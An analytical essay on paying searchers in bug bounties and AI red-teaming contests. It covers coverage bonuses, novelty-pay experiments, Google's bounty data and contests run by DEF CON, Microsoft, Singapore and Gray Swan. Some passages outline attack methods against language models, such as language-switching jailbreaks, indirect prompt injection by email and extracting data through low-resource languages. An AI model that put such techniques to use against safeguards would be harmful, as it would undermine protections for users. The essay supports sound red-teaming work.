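Coverage in a bounty, like punctuality in a job, is easy to measure. A judge can count categories in seconds, but working out how much harm a finding would have averted can take days. A large reward for coverage may therefore draw attention away from depth, such as checking whether a seemingly minor weakness could let an attacker take over the whole system. But the case for a fixed wage doesn't carry over to a public contest, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without any incentive and will direct it wherever the employer asks. That could describe a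 salaried security team, but it poorly describes strangers who can spend the weekend on another company's bounty.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by cutting the rewards for competing tasks. In the search model, prices of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 produce the same even split of effort as prices of 1, 2 and 4, for a quarter of the money. This saving disappears if the searcher can leave. When each hour costs the searcher the same amount, hours worked rise with the square of pay, so a searcher on a quarter of the pay would work a sixteenth of the hours.

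*Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined the bonus contracts of car dealership managers. Firms appear to base the main bonus on the best measure they have and use others to balance incentives across tasks. An equivalent bounty would base most of the pay on severity and a smaller part on coverage.

### When several searchers want the same finding

Paying in proportion to harm is no longer always best once searchers compete. Suppose two searchers each choose one flaw to look for. Repairing the first flaw averts $10,000 of harm, and anyone who looks for it will find it. Repairing the second averts $16,000, but a searcher who looks for it has only a one in four chance of finding it, so looking for it is worth $4,000 on average. The organiser pays only the first person to report each flaw, and the payment equals the harm averted.

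Both searchers look for the first flaw, because an even chance of finding it first is worth $5,000 to each, compared with $4,000 for seeking the harder flaw. The second searcher adds nothing, because the other would have found the first flaw anyway. If the organiser raises the reward for the harder flaw to $24,000, looking for it is worth $6,000 and one searcher switches. The expected harm averted rises from $10,000 to $14,000, even though the new reward is 50% more than the harder flaw is worth.

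Kleinberg and Oren (2011) model this problem in science in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*. Each researcher picks one project, projects differ in importance and difficulty, and those who succeed at the same project share the credit equally. They prove that giving credit in proportion to importance generally spreads researchers badly across projects, and that a community can fix this by giving some projects more credit than their importance deserves or by favouring some researchers over others. *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) summarises the lesson as a need to over-reward key challenges so that somebody solves them. This is a better argument for a coverage bonus than variety for its own sake, but it supports extra pay only where competition leaves too few people working on a worthwhile category.

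*Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* (Carmon, Fosli and Gruver, 2018), a student report that builds on Kleinberg and Oren's model, restates their proof that when credit is shared equally, the outcome is always at least half as good as the best possible. It then shows that this guarantee disappears if everyone who succeeds gets full credit. Suppose there are 100 researchers and 100 projects, all certain to succeed, and one project is very slightly more important than the rest. With full credit for duplicates, all 100 researchers choose that project and the other 99 go undone. A discount for duplicates may not help much. If each researcher who shares a success loses only 10% of the credit, a project just over 11% more important than the others still attracts everyone.

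An AI contest that rewards every entrant for the same success has this weakness. A coverage bonus can't easily fix it, because searchers with the same skills tend to make the same choice when offered the same prices. In the example with two flaws, if duplicates earned full pay, the organiser would have to offer more than $40,000 for the harder flaw to attract anyone, and would then attract both searchers. No price would reliably lead one searcher to each flaw. Novelty pay avoids this because the reward for a category falls as findings in it accumulate.

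Carmon and colleagues also found that dislike of being beaten can help. They added a penalty for researchers whose chosen project someone else solves. For identical researchers, a suitable penalty raised the guaranteed result from half of the best possible to more than two-thirds, because it kept them away from crowded projects. Fear of failure had the opposite effect, since researchers who accept only projects with a good chance of success can leave the community with a very bad outcome. A bounty hunter who needs the income may well choose projects the same way.

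In Kleinberg and Oren's model, each researcher picks a single project, but a bounty hunter can divide a week among several categories. *Incentives and Efficiency in Uncertain Collaborative Environments* (2013), by Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović, allows contributors to split their effort. It shows that paying people roughly in proportion to what they add to everyone else's contributions brings the total close to the best possible, even when their abilities are uncertain. In natural cases, the total was almost 95% of the optimum. An organiser would find this rule hard to copy because they would have to estimate what the other hunters would have found anyway.

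Simple bonuses can also fall short even without competition. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016), by Bergstrom, Foster and Song, notes that earlier models include cases where a credit system has too few adjustable parts to produce an efficient result. This happens in the second world if the organiser can set only one bonus, which applies equally to data leaks and forbidden actions. The organiser's best option is to pay 2.4 times the price of harmful text for both, which averts 61 of a possible 84 units of harm. Any larger bonus sends too many hours to data leaks.

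### Whether more searchers mean more breadth

An organiser could recruit more people instead of changing the pay, and hope that they look in different places. In *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, Terwiesch and Xu (2008) model contests in which a company offers a prize for the best solution to a problem. A solution's quality is a single number that depends on the solver's expertise, effort and luck. They prove that each solver puts in less effort as more solvers enter, because each has a smaller chance of winning. Open entry can still be best for the company, because more solvers produce more varied attempts and the company needs only one to be excellent.

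Looking for weaknesses is closest to what Terwiesch and Xu call a trial-and-error problem, where solvers run experiments and submit their best result. If the prize and costs would lead two solvers to run 25 experiments each, ten solvers would run only 9 each, but the total would rise from 50 to 90. Terwiesch and Xu prove that open entry is always best for such problems when the company cares only about the best solution, but it is not best when the company cares about the average quality of the submissions.

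Neither aim quite matches that of a defender, who wants to find many different serious weaknesses. The proof also assumes that experiments by different solvers add up fully, so that four by one person and six by another are as good as ten by one person. This assumption fails when searchers all start with the same popular trick, as the many duplicate reports in bounties suggest. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect a larger crowd to make more attempts, but only weak reason to expect those attempts to cover more categories.

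Recruiting people with *different* skills is more promising. Suppose a second searcher, who also has 84 hours, joins the first but finds forbidden actions easiest and harmful text hardest, so that $a$ is 1, 2 and 4 for the three categories. Under flat pay, this searcher spends 4, 16 and 64 hours on them. Together the two spend 68, 32 and 68 hours, a fairly broad search without any bonus. Terwiesch and Xu cite a study that linked success to attracting specialists with diverse interests. It covered 166 scientific problems posted on InnoCentive, a company that runs such contests.

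The organiser's description of the task also affects how widely people search. In *Managing Delegated Search Over Design Spaces*, Erat and Krishnan (2012) modelled contests in which a firm leaves the search for solutions to an open-ended design problem to outsiders. They assume that specifying the problem is costly, and analyse how the specification and the awards together affect the breadth of search. In a bounty, the list of categories is part of the specification, so the organiser influences the breadth of search by writing that list, before setting any price.

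### One quick finding per category

The fixed-price model rewards every finding in a neglected category, but many real bonuses, such as DARPA's semifinal multiplier, reward only the first. Such a bonus may not change the search. In the three-category example, a searcher needs about 4 minutes to find one case of harmful text, 15 minutes for a data leak and an hour for a forbidden action. The flat-pay searcher already finds two forbidden actions, so a prize for covering all three categories would pay for coverage that would happen without it.

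A higher threshold would have more effect. Suppose each finding earns $100 and the organiser adds a prize for five findings about forbidden actions. Reaching five takes 25 hours and means giving up about $265 of other income, so a prize slightly above $265 is enough to make the searcher do this. In the second world, that prize raises the harm averted from 56 to 74. Breadth pay also averts 74, but it costs about $6,350 at $100 per unit of price, compared with about $4,200 for flat pay plus the prize. However, with the prize the searcher stops at five such findings, while the best search for that world would find eight.

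Either bonus also gives searchers a reason to choose the easiest finding that counts. The model treats all findings within a category as equally useful, but the forbidden actions an assistant can be made to take range from archiving an email without permission to emptying a bank account. If these easy findings avert only 1 unit of harm each instead of 8, breadth pay averts 37 units, the same as in the first world, even though the category contains the worst weaknesses in the system. Organisers can respond by setting a quality floor, which is a minimum severity or reliability that a finding must reach to earn a bonus.

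### Moving a finding across a boundary

Searchers can also collect a bonus by reclassifying what they find, without changing what they look for. For example, an assistant that reveals a password in a rude message has both produced harmful text and leaked data, so a searcher will naturally file the report under whichever category pays more.

If searchers under breadth pay can pass off every finding of harmful text as a forbidden action, each one earns 4 instead of 1. A searcher then spends about 75 hours on harmful text and fewer than 5 on each of the other categories, a more lopsided split than under flat pay. The published list would contain about 37 findings under forbidden actions and none under harmful text, so readers would wrongly conclude that the bonus had worked very well.

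Relabelling does less damage when searchers can relabel only some of their findings. If they can relabel a quarter of the harmful-text findings, the average pay for one rises to 1.75. A searcher then spends 51 hours on harmful text and about 17 hours, instead of 28, on each of the other two categories. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that when workers can use their own resources to manipulate a measure, the employer should weigh that waste against the genuine effort the incentive produces. By the same reasoning, a coverage bonus should be smaller where categories overlap, as they did in DARPA's contest.

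### Splitting one category into three

Even if every searcher labels findings honestly, the way the organiser divides categories can change where they search. Suppose the organiser sets prices so that searchers spend the same number of hours on every category, as the breadth prices did. It then divides one of the three categories into three equal parts. The system and the available findings stay the same, so someone who spreads a given number of hours evenly over the parts finds as much as they would have by spending those hours on the undivided category.

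Dividing harmful text into three parts doesn't change how many hours it gets under flat pay. Each part has an ease of $4/\sqrt{3}$, whose square is 16/3, so the three parts together still get 64 hours. Under the equal-hours rule, however, the list now has five categories that get 16.8 hours each, so harmful text gets three shares, or 50.4 hours.

| Organiser's list | Hours (text, leaks, actions) | Harm averted, weights 1, 1, 1 | Harm averted, weights 1, 1, 8 |
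|---|---|---|---|
| Three categories | 28, 28, 28 | 37 | 74 |
| Harmful text split into three | 50.4, 16.8, 16.8 | 41 | 69 |
| Forbidden actions split into three | 16.8, 16.8, 50.4 | 32 | 81 |

Splitting harmful text raises the price of a finding there by 73%, although nobody has decided that harmful text matters more. Splitting forbidden actions happens to bring the search close to the best possible 84 in the second world, but makes it worse in the first. An organiser will probably divide a kind of harm it has studied for years more finely than one it has only just noticed. Under an equal-hours rule, the familiar harm would then get the most search effort.

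## How searchers respond when pay changes

The effort model assumes that searchers know what each category pays and divide their hours to earn the most. Experiments and bounty records give some idea of how well this describes real searchers.

### Two experiments with novelty pay

In *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) report two preregistered experiments on paying red-teamers for novelty. They recruited 521 people in April 2025 and 554 in July through Prolific, a website that finds participants for paid studies. Their paper is an unfinished draft from September 2025. Walter's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026), contains a fuller analysis.

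Each participant had three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model with weak safeguards, and tried to get it to write harassing replies. Nobody told them what to write. An OpenAI moderation tool immediately gave each reply a harm score from 0 to 1. The software also gave each reply a novelty score. It converted the reply into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning, then measured its distance from the most similar reply that anyone in the same group had already obtained. If the earlier replies were all about politics, a reply about sport would score high. Replies from the same chat didn't count against each other, so participants could refine an attack without losing novelty.

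The control group saw only the harm score and earned a bonus proportional to it. The other group saw both scores and earned a bonus proportional to harm times novelty. In both groups, only the best-paying reply in each chat counted toward the bonus.

Multiplying pay by a novelty score below 1 lowers it, which could make people try less hard. The experimenters therefore used two scales. In the first experiment, the score ran from 0 to 1, so a reply could earn at most what it would have earned in the control group. In the second, it ran from 1 to 2, so a reply earned at least that much. If novelty pay did worse in both, low pay could not be the whole explanation.

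The second scale also made novelty matter less. Raising a reply's novelty from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles its pay in the first experiment but increases it by 23% in the second, assuming the second scale just adds 1 to the novelty score.

The table shows average scores for the reply in each chat with the highest product of harm and novelty. Novelty is on the 0-to-1 scale throughout.

| | First experiment: harm pay | First experiment: novelty pay | Second experiment: harm pay | Second experiment: novelty pay |
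|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Harm times novelty | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

Novelty pay, which rewarded harm times novelty, lowered that product by about a fifth in each experiment. Harm fell by more than a fifth, and novelty barely changed.

The draft gives p-values of 0.025 and 0.037 for the fall in the combined score. These come from one-sided tests for a fall, although the preregistered prediction was that novelty pay would help. The two-sided tests in Walter's dissertation are more appropriate and give 0.050 and 0.074. The evidence that harm fell is stronger, with two-sided p-values of 0.005 and 0.016.

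Participants on novelty pay wrote only slightly more varied messages. The average distance of a message from the centre of its group's messages rose by 0.3% in the first experiment and 0.2% in the second. Both differences are statistically significant. The model's replies were not consistently more diverse.

### Why novelty pay backfired

Walter argues that participants struggled to pursue two goals at once. A language model sorted the participants' messages by type of attack, and the mix was similar under both kinds of pay. But most types of attack produced less harmful replies under novelty pay. In the first experiment, for example, chats that included calls for violence had an average harm score of 0.23 under novelty pay and 0.35 under harm pay. So switching to less effective types of attack was apparently not the main reason that novelty pay led to less harmful replies.

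Lower effort may have contributed to the fall in harm in the first experiment, where the novelty group sent 8.5 messages per chat and the control group sent 9.3. In the second experiment, where novelty paid better, harm still fell even though the two groups sent almost the same number of messages.

The score was also a poor guide to where to look. Participants could tell from a low novelty score that someone had already obtained a similar reply, but not what was still untried. A category bonus is easier to act on because it specifies which categories are neglected. The experiments are therefore better evidence about novelty pay than about coverage bonuses in general.

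Many participants had little success under either rule. Walter split them at the median by bonus earned, and the upper half produced nearly all the harm times novelty. This is partly inevitable because the bonus depended on harm. Novelty pay didn't beat harm pay in either half. Participants also relied heavily on direct abuse, although indirect approaches such as role-play produced more harmful replies. Teaching them which attacks work might have helped more than changing the bonus.

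### Harm per euro

Rehse and colleagues report that novelty pay produced more novelty-weighted harm per euro of bonus in the first experiment but less in the second. The pay formulas are enough to explain this reversal.

A reply with a harm score of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.37, which is close to the average, scores 0.185 on the combined measure, no matter who obtained it.

| Pay rule | Units of bonus paid for the reply | Combined score per unit of bonus |
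|---|---|---|
| Harm pay | 0.500 | 0.37 |
| Novelty pay, scale 0 to 1 | 0.185 | 1.00 |
| Novelty pay, scale 1 to 2 | 0.685 | 0.27 |

The same response from participants makes novelty pay look cost-effective in one experiment and wasteful in the other. If the organisers had cut the control group's bonus to 37% of its level and participants had carried on as before, harm pay would have looked as efficient as novelty pay did in the first experiment. The draft treats the first result as partly a sign that novelty pay suits the organiser's aims, but in a later analysis Walter calls the gain an artefact of the payment structure.

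### Counting only the harmful replies

An organiser has little use for a novel reply that is harmless, so Walter repeated the comparison using only replies above a minimum harm score of 0.10, then 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

Among replies that scored at least 0.50 for harm, average novelty was higher under novelty pay than under harm pay, at 0.425 versus 0.406 in the first experiment and 0.419 versus 0.403 in the second. The difference was significant at every harm threshold tested in the second experiment and at all but the highest in the first. Results for the product of harm and novelty scores were less consistent. Novelty pay did significantly better at the three lower thresholds in the first experiment, but only at the highest in the second.

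Walter concludes that novelty pay can steer people towards unexplored areas once low-quality replies are excluded. However, the pay rule also affects which replies pass the quality threshold. If novelty pay distracted weaker participants so much that their replies no longer passed, the remaining replies would come mostly from stronger participants. The average could then rise even if nobody had become better at finding novel, harmful replies. A fair test of the threshold would include it in the pay rule from the start.

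### How far the experiments generalise

These experiments tested one weakly guarded model for one kind of harm, and an automated tool did all the judging. The participants were members of the public who typically spent little more than half an hour on the study, including the instructions. A professional who spends weeks on a bounty has far more time to learn how to meet two goals at once.

The novelty score also measures difference in meaning rather than coverage of harm categories. Two insults on different subjects could be far apart in meaning yet belong to the same category, so a participant could earn novelty pay without showing the organiser a new kind of weakness.

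The draft has placeholders for missing tables and gives inconsistent participant counts. Its introduction and conclusion give "over 200", while its methods section gives 521 and 554. Walter's version gives a total of 1,075, the sum of the two figures in the methods section. It also corrects the draft's statement that the two groups sent similar numbers of messages in both experiments.

### When Google tripled its top rewards

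The best evidence on higher bounties comes from Google, which raised the top reward in its main bounty from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024. Rewards there had barely changed since 2013. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), most of them Google researchers, compared the bugs reported to that bounty before the increase with those reported in the six months after. Their data covered 957 distinct bugs reported by 487 people in 2023 and 2024. They used two other Google bounties, whose posted rewards had not changed, as a comparison group.

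The increase depended on the target's tier. Google puts products where a flaw could have global impact in Tier 0, and rewards for that tier rose most. Tier 3 rewards stayed the same. Reviewers separately record a bug's severity and mark reports of exceptional quality as high merit.

The table includes each group's elasticity, the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. An elasticity of 1 means doubling the reward doubles the number of bugs.

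| Bugs | Per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4, 48.3 | $1,507, $4,175 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9, 15.3 | $2,292, $7,558 | 0.24 |
| High merit | 1.5, 4.7 | $5,064, $13,017 | 1.34 |

In the effort model, a searcher who can choose their hours has an elasticity of exactly 1. Google's overall elasticity was much lower, so the company paid far more per bug for a modest increase in the total number of bugs, although high-merit reports more than tripled.

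Tier 0 bugs increased by three a month, from about 1% of all bugs to about 7%. Wang and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 7.2 for these bugs, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4. Google had been receiving only about one such bug every three months, so a few more make a very large percentage difference.

Some of the additional effort probably came from Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google products. Its share of bugs fell from about 29% to 14%, which implies a drop from roughly ten bugs a month to seven. The drop came even though the top reward for a bug in an ordinary product had more than doubled, to $75,000. The effort model predicts this pattern, because searchers with fixed hours respond to relative pay. But Google also rewrote the descriptions of its product groups when it changed the rewards, which could have moved some bugs between tiers even if nobody changed where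 they looked.

The clearest shift was towards the targets that Google had started paying most for. The mix of bugs changed less by severity. The share of high-severity bugs rose only slightly, and the share of low-severity bugs more than doubled, though they were still rare.

It is less certain how much of the overall increase the rewards caused. Wang and colleagues estimated a sudden jump of 10 bugs a month in July 2024, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28. The jump in Tier 0 bugs was clearer, at 2.3 a month (p = 0.028). When they left out bugs in Google's cloud products, the total no longer rose, although Tier 0 and high-merit bugs still did. The elasticities are also rough because the average reward depends on which bugs people find. In the comparison bounties, the average rose by 76% even though the posted rewards hadn't changed.

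### Who responded to the higher rewards

In 2024, Google attracted a small group of unusually productive newcomers, most of whom had not come from its other bounties. Existing participants also found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs. The number of newcomers each month did not rise noticeably.

Wang and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of bug hunter. Professionals depend on bounties for income and go where the pay is best. Others come across a bug while using a product and report it if the reward is worth the effort. Raising the reward from $5,000 to $15,000 may change what a professional works on that month, although it won't make casual users come across more bugs.

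If this is right, a coverage bonus will mostly influence a small group of professionals. That could be enough to change which vulnerabilities are found, since a few people find many of the serious bugs. The effect is also hard to predict because it depends on what those few people are good at.

Google's change paid more for important targets whether or not anyone had already found bugs there, so it was not a coverage bonus. But it shows that people can respond to a published price list within months. The participants in the novelty experiments had less than an hour and a score that changed with every reply.

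### Moving on when the easy bugs run out

A searcher who runs out of easy bugs can look for harder ones in the same product or for easy ones elsewhere. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied this choice using payment records from 35 public bounty programs on HackerOne.

Most bounties had a surge of finds in the weeks after launch, followed by a long decline. Across the 35, the rate of finds fell roughly as

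$$\text{finds per week} \propto t^{-0.4}$$

where $t$ is the time since launch. At that rate, a bounty in its fortieth week gets about 40% as many finds as in its fourth. Individual bounties could differ a lot, and Twitter's rate of finds stayed almost constant.

Rewards generally rose as a searcher found more bugs in a bounty, but not fast enough to make up for the difficulty of finding another. Maillart and colleagues estimated that the chance of reaching a $k$th find in the same bounty falls as $k^{-1.85}$, while the total reward up to that point rises as $k^{1.40}$. Multiplying them gives an expected payoff of

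$$U_k \propto k^{-1.85} \times k^{1.40} = k^{-0.45}$$

Each doubling of $k$ therefore cuts the expected payoff by about 27%. When a searcher's finds across all bounties are counted together, the payoff instead grows as $k^{0.19}$, or about 14% per doubling. These figures don't account for the searcher's time, which isn't in the records, but they give searchers a clear reason to move between bounties.

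The monthly figures suggest that searchers move to new bounties. In the simplest model, each new bounty launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing bounty. There was weaker evidence that new bounties with higher rewards drew more reports away. Younger bounties lost the most reports, though Maillart and colleagues had expected older ones to. The data can't rule out other causes, such as holidays or platform changes that affected both launches and reports in the same month.

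Competition from other bounties limits what a coverage bonus can do. The effort model covers only the choice between a hard category and easier ones in the same system, but bounty hunters can also switch to easy categories in a new bounty. A bonus large enough to make a team that works on only one system search the hard category may therefore be too small for bounty hunters.

Adding people may also increase breadth more than getting more work from the same people. Maillart and colleagues found that twice as many participants went with about 2.1 times as many bugs. They recommend putting resources into recruiting newcomers instead of trying to keep those who have already done well, because each person has a particular set of skills and soon runs out of bugs that those skills can find. However, some of the correlation could arise because a product with many bugs is likely to attract more people.

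### What outsiders find

If outsiders look in different places from a company's own staff, a bounty adds breadth even under flat pay. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) tested this using 25,358 valid security reports on the Chromium web browser, the open-source basis of Google Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. Outsiders submitted 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones.

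Reports from outsiders and insiders differed significantly in every respect tested, including the type of weakness, the part of the browser and the severity. In Chromium, insiders most often reported errors at the boundaries of memory buffers, while outsiders most often reported the use of memory after the program had released it. In Firefox, both groups most often reported boundary errors, but outsiders reported flaws most often in the code that handles web page structure, and insiders in the code that compiles JavaScript.

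Outsiders also focused more on stable releases, the versions that ordinary people use. In Chromium, these accounted for 79% of outside reports, compared with 50% of inside reports. The rest mainly affected development releases, which testers use first. Atefi and colleagues found no evidence that the companies paid more for flaws in stable releases, so something other than pay, perhaps familiarity with the public version, led outsiders to focus on them.

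An organiser should therefore check which vulnerabilities its own staff already find before setting a bonus. Staff may already cover a category well even if it seems neglected in the bounty, and extra pay would then fund a second search for the same vulnerabilities. The organiser can't tell this from the published list of bounty findings, because it leaves out the staff's work.

Some overlap between searchers is useful evidence, however, because an attacker might also find a flaw that several people found independently. More than one person reported 8.6% of the flaws in Chromium's stable releases and 4.3% of those in its development releases. For Firefox, the figures were 9.3% and 12.4%. These rates depend on how many people are looking and how quickly the company fixes flaws. They are much lower than the 30–40% of bounty submissions that are duplicates, partly because they are percentages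 of flaws rather than of reports.

Repeat discoveries were most common in the first few days after the original report, and some flaws stayed hidden for a long time. Atefi and colleagues infer that a limited number of flaws are easy to find and a larger number are ones few people would ever find. Paying for rare finds shifts effort towards the harder flaws. This is worthwhile if attackers are more patient or skilled than bounty hunters, but much less so if attackers also pick the easy flaws.

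Atefi and colleagues also compared outside reports with flaws that attackers had exploited, but could identify only 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. The exploited flaws were more severe. In Firefox, 63% were critical, compared with 26% of outside reports. All of the exploited Chromium flaws affected stable releases, which suggests that outsiders were right to prefer those releases. Boundary errors were the most exploited type in both browsers and were also common in outside reports. The clearest mismatch was in XPConnect, a Firefox component that had the most exploited flaws but few outside reports. With so few cases, one attacker reusing a technique could produce that result.

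### When searchers use AI

All of this evidence comes from a time when people did most of the searching. Wang and colleagues ended their main study in 2024 partly because AI tools for finding and reporting bugs became popular in 2025. They say these tools led to an influx of worthless reports that year, which greatly increased reviewers' workload, "sometimes to a critical degree".

The follow-up figures run to September 2025. The total number of bugs found through the bounty that had raised its rewards kept growing, as did the number of newcomers, including those who found at least one real bug. But Tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off later in the year. AI may have made it easier for beginners to find ordinary bugs, and the best hunters may have already found the more accessible serious ones. The higher rewards could also have taken time to attract newcomers. Other companies raised their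 rewards or opened bounties for AI products during 2025, so the figures aren't enough to separate these explanations.

Worthless reports make a bounty more expensive to run because the organiser has to review them, even though it doesn't pay rewards for them. Suppose each review costs $50. If one report in ten is valid, the organiser spends $500 on reviews for each valid report. If AI tools bring in so many bad reports that only one in a hundred is valid, that rises to $5,000, which is more than Google's average reward after the increase. A higher reward can make this worse because it attracts people who send in speculative reports as well as people who do careful work.

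In October 2026, Google stopped taking product vulnerability reports in its open-source bounty, one of the two comparison bounties in the 2024 study. No reward level solves the problem of bad reports if they take almost no effort to send but an engineer's time to check.

Coverage bonuses are especially vulnerable to mass-produced AI reports. A human specialist who wants a bonus for a new category usually has to learn something first, which limits how many categories they try. Someone with an AI tool can generate a plausible report for every category on the organiser's list in an afternoon. If even a few are accepted, the bonuses may cover the cost of producing the rest, and reviewers have to check every report.

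AI tools that find real bugs may help much more in some categories than in others. In the effort model's example, flat pay leads a searcher to spend 64 of 84 hours on harmful text. A tool that triples the findings from any given number of hours in every category leaves that split unchanged. If the tool helps only with harmful text, the searcher spends 81 hours there and less than one on forbidden actions. Breadth prices of 1, 2 and 4, which split the hours evenly without the tool, would then put about 69 hours into harmful text. An organiser that set its bonus to suit human searchers would have to adjust it whenever the tools improved.

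## What AI red-teaming contests found under their own rules

DEF CON, Microsoft, Singapore's government and Gray Swan have run AI red-teaming contests, and each paid for breadth differently or tried to steer entrants by other means. Unlike the experiments on novelty pay, none of these contests randomised its pay rule, so their results mix the effects of pay with those of the targets, the entrants and the judges. The results can show whether entrants behaved as expected under a given rule, but not what the same people would have done under another.

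### Two contests at DEF CON

In 2023, each entrant at DEF CON had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible on eight language models. The challenges included political misinformation, demographic bias, cybersecurity and claims of AI sentience. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, the challenges appeared in random order, which spread attention across them without any bonus. The winners' prize was a graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*.

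The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, list 2,244 users, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages. Few conversations led to a submission to the judges. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* counts 2,702 submissions, or 1.2 per user, so hardly anyone can have come close to covering all 21 challenges.

The share of submissions that succeeded was 76% for bad maths, 61% for false geography and 45% for false legal information. Entrants had little reason to submit a conversation that had plainly failed. Judges can also check a wrong sum more easily than a claim of bias. A high rate may therefore mean that the evidence was clear-cut, and it is a poor measure of how often the models went wrong in ordinary use.

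The single target of the 2024 contest was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, paired with WildGuard, a model that filtered harmful requests. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 entrants sent in 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

The organisers changed the pay after half a day of judging, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. They raised the bounty for showing a general flaw, one that required a change to the model card, tenfold to $500. They also added a $50 tier for a single prompt that made the model violate the card. The judges went back over every report and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. They then barred jailbreaks from the $50 tier, although a jailbreak could still earn $500 as part of a general flaw.

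That last change worked like a crude coverage bonus, because another single-prompt jailbreak now earned nothing, while a single prompt that exposed a different kind of failure still earned $50.

The organisers had good reason to ask for more than single failures. AI Village points out that a searcher needs only about 100 guesses to catch a model that behaves well 99% of the time. Single failures were so easy to find that McGregor and colleagues describe entrants mass-producing jailbreaks to collect $50 for each. One judge asked for 20 different prompts before paying $500 for a general flaw, or $25 per prompt. The entrant would have earned $1,000 if the judges had accepted the same prompts one at a time.

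The entrant who supplied those 20 prompts describes his entries in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. His first bounty was for a jailbreak that relied on switching between languages. After the rules changed, he asked an organiser what counted as a flaw, then noticed that the model card didn't cover legal advice. He got the model to summarise laws that didn't exist, first with eight prompts and then with 12 more. The submission won the prize for best single report, and the organisers added a warning to the model card against relying on the model for professional advice.

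Another entrant began with single jailbreaks and later won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus. He earned $2,350 in all, almost a third of the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments, so these payments may have helped produce the general findings as well as the many repetitive ones.

Both men changed their approach after the pay changed, but both had also received a lot of personal advice from the judges. McGregor and colleagues don't compare the mix of reports before and after the pay change. Over the whole event, the vast majority of reports concerned the content filter. This may reflect the interests of people who attend a hacking conference. The organisers had also connected WildGuard to OLMo in a more permissive way than they expected, which made jailbreaks easier.

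### Paying more for what few teams solve

Microsoft's contest, which opened in December 2024, used a form of novelty pay. Entrants emailed a simulated assistant to try to make it take an action its user hadn't requested. Each combination of scenario, defence and language model formed a separate level (Microsoft, *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, 2025). With four scenarios, five defences and two models, there were 40 levels.

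A team's points for a level depended on how many teams had solved it before and how many solved it in total. Microsoft set the points at

$$\max(30{,}000,\; 40{,}000 \times 0.95^{i}) \times 0.85^{s}$$

where $i$ is the number of teams that solved the level earlier and $s$ is the total number that solved it, including this one. The first term rewards speed, but only modestly, since it never falls below three-quarters of its starting value. The second term shrinks everyone's points each time another team succeeds. A team that alone solves a level gets 34,000 points. If 20 teams solve it, even the first gets only about 1,550. One level that nobody else can solve is therefore worth more than being first on 20 such popular levels.

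The top teams solved 35 or 36 of the 40 levels. Only the first four teams won money from the $10,000 pool, so the few hardest levels probably mattered a great deal to the ranking. Paying only those four gave the leaders a strong reason to attack the defences that had stopped everyone else.

But all 40 levels used the same basic attack, an indirect prompt injection by email. Paying for scarcity therefore spread effort across defences and settings, not across types of attack, which suits an organiser who wants to compare defences. If the same formula were applied to a list of harms, it would pay most for whichever harm was hardest to elicit, even if that harm did little damage.

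Singapore's government ran a smaller contest in January 2026, with more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. All seven challenges involved making an application leak data, according to *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), published by IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator. Points depended on how often participants solved each challenge. Separate prizes went to the top three participants in English and to the best from each country in regional languages.

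The language prizes guaranteed a reward for searching in Khmer or Lao, even if searching in English was more profitable. One participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get data out of an application in English, but got it immediately with one simple question in Khmer. One participant's experience is weak evidence, but IMDA also reports that applications generally leaked data sooner in languages they weren't tuned for.

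On the second day of its 2024 contest, DEF CON began requiring reports in English because the judges struggled to grade those in Japanese and Korean. The rule made judging manageable, but it removed the reward for exploring a type of weakness an entrant had already found.

### The $171,800 agent challenge

Gray Swan's 2025 contest with the UK AI Security Institute was far larger. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 forbidden behaviours, and about 62,000 attempts succeeded. Gray Swan divided the prize money as follows.

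| Prize | Total | Who earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | Entrants with successes in the most cells, in a wave or overall |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | Everyone with successes, in proportion to their number |
| First to complete a set | $25,800 | The first entrant to succeed on all of a wave's behaviours on one model ($300 each) |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | The 20 entrants who found the most harmless requests that models refused |
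| Newcomers | $5,000 | The first 50 new entrants to succeed ($100 each) |

Waves averaged 11 behaviours, so the $300 prize came to about $27 per cell, while the shared pools paid an average of 72 cents per success. But only one person could win the $300 for each model in each wave, so the prize would have meant little to entrants with no hope of being first. For most entrants, the incentive to seek breadth came from the counting rule, under which a second success in the same cell earned nothing.

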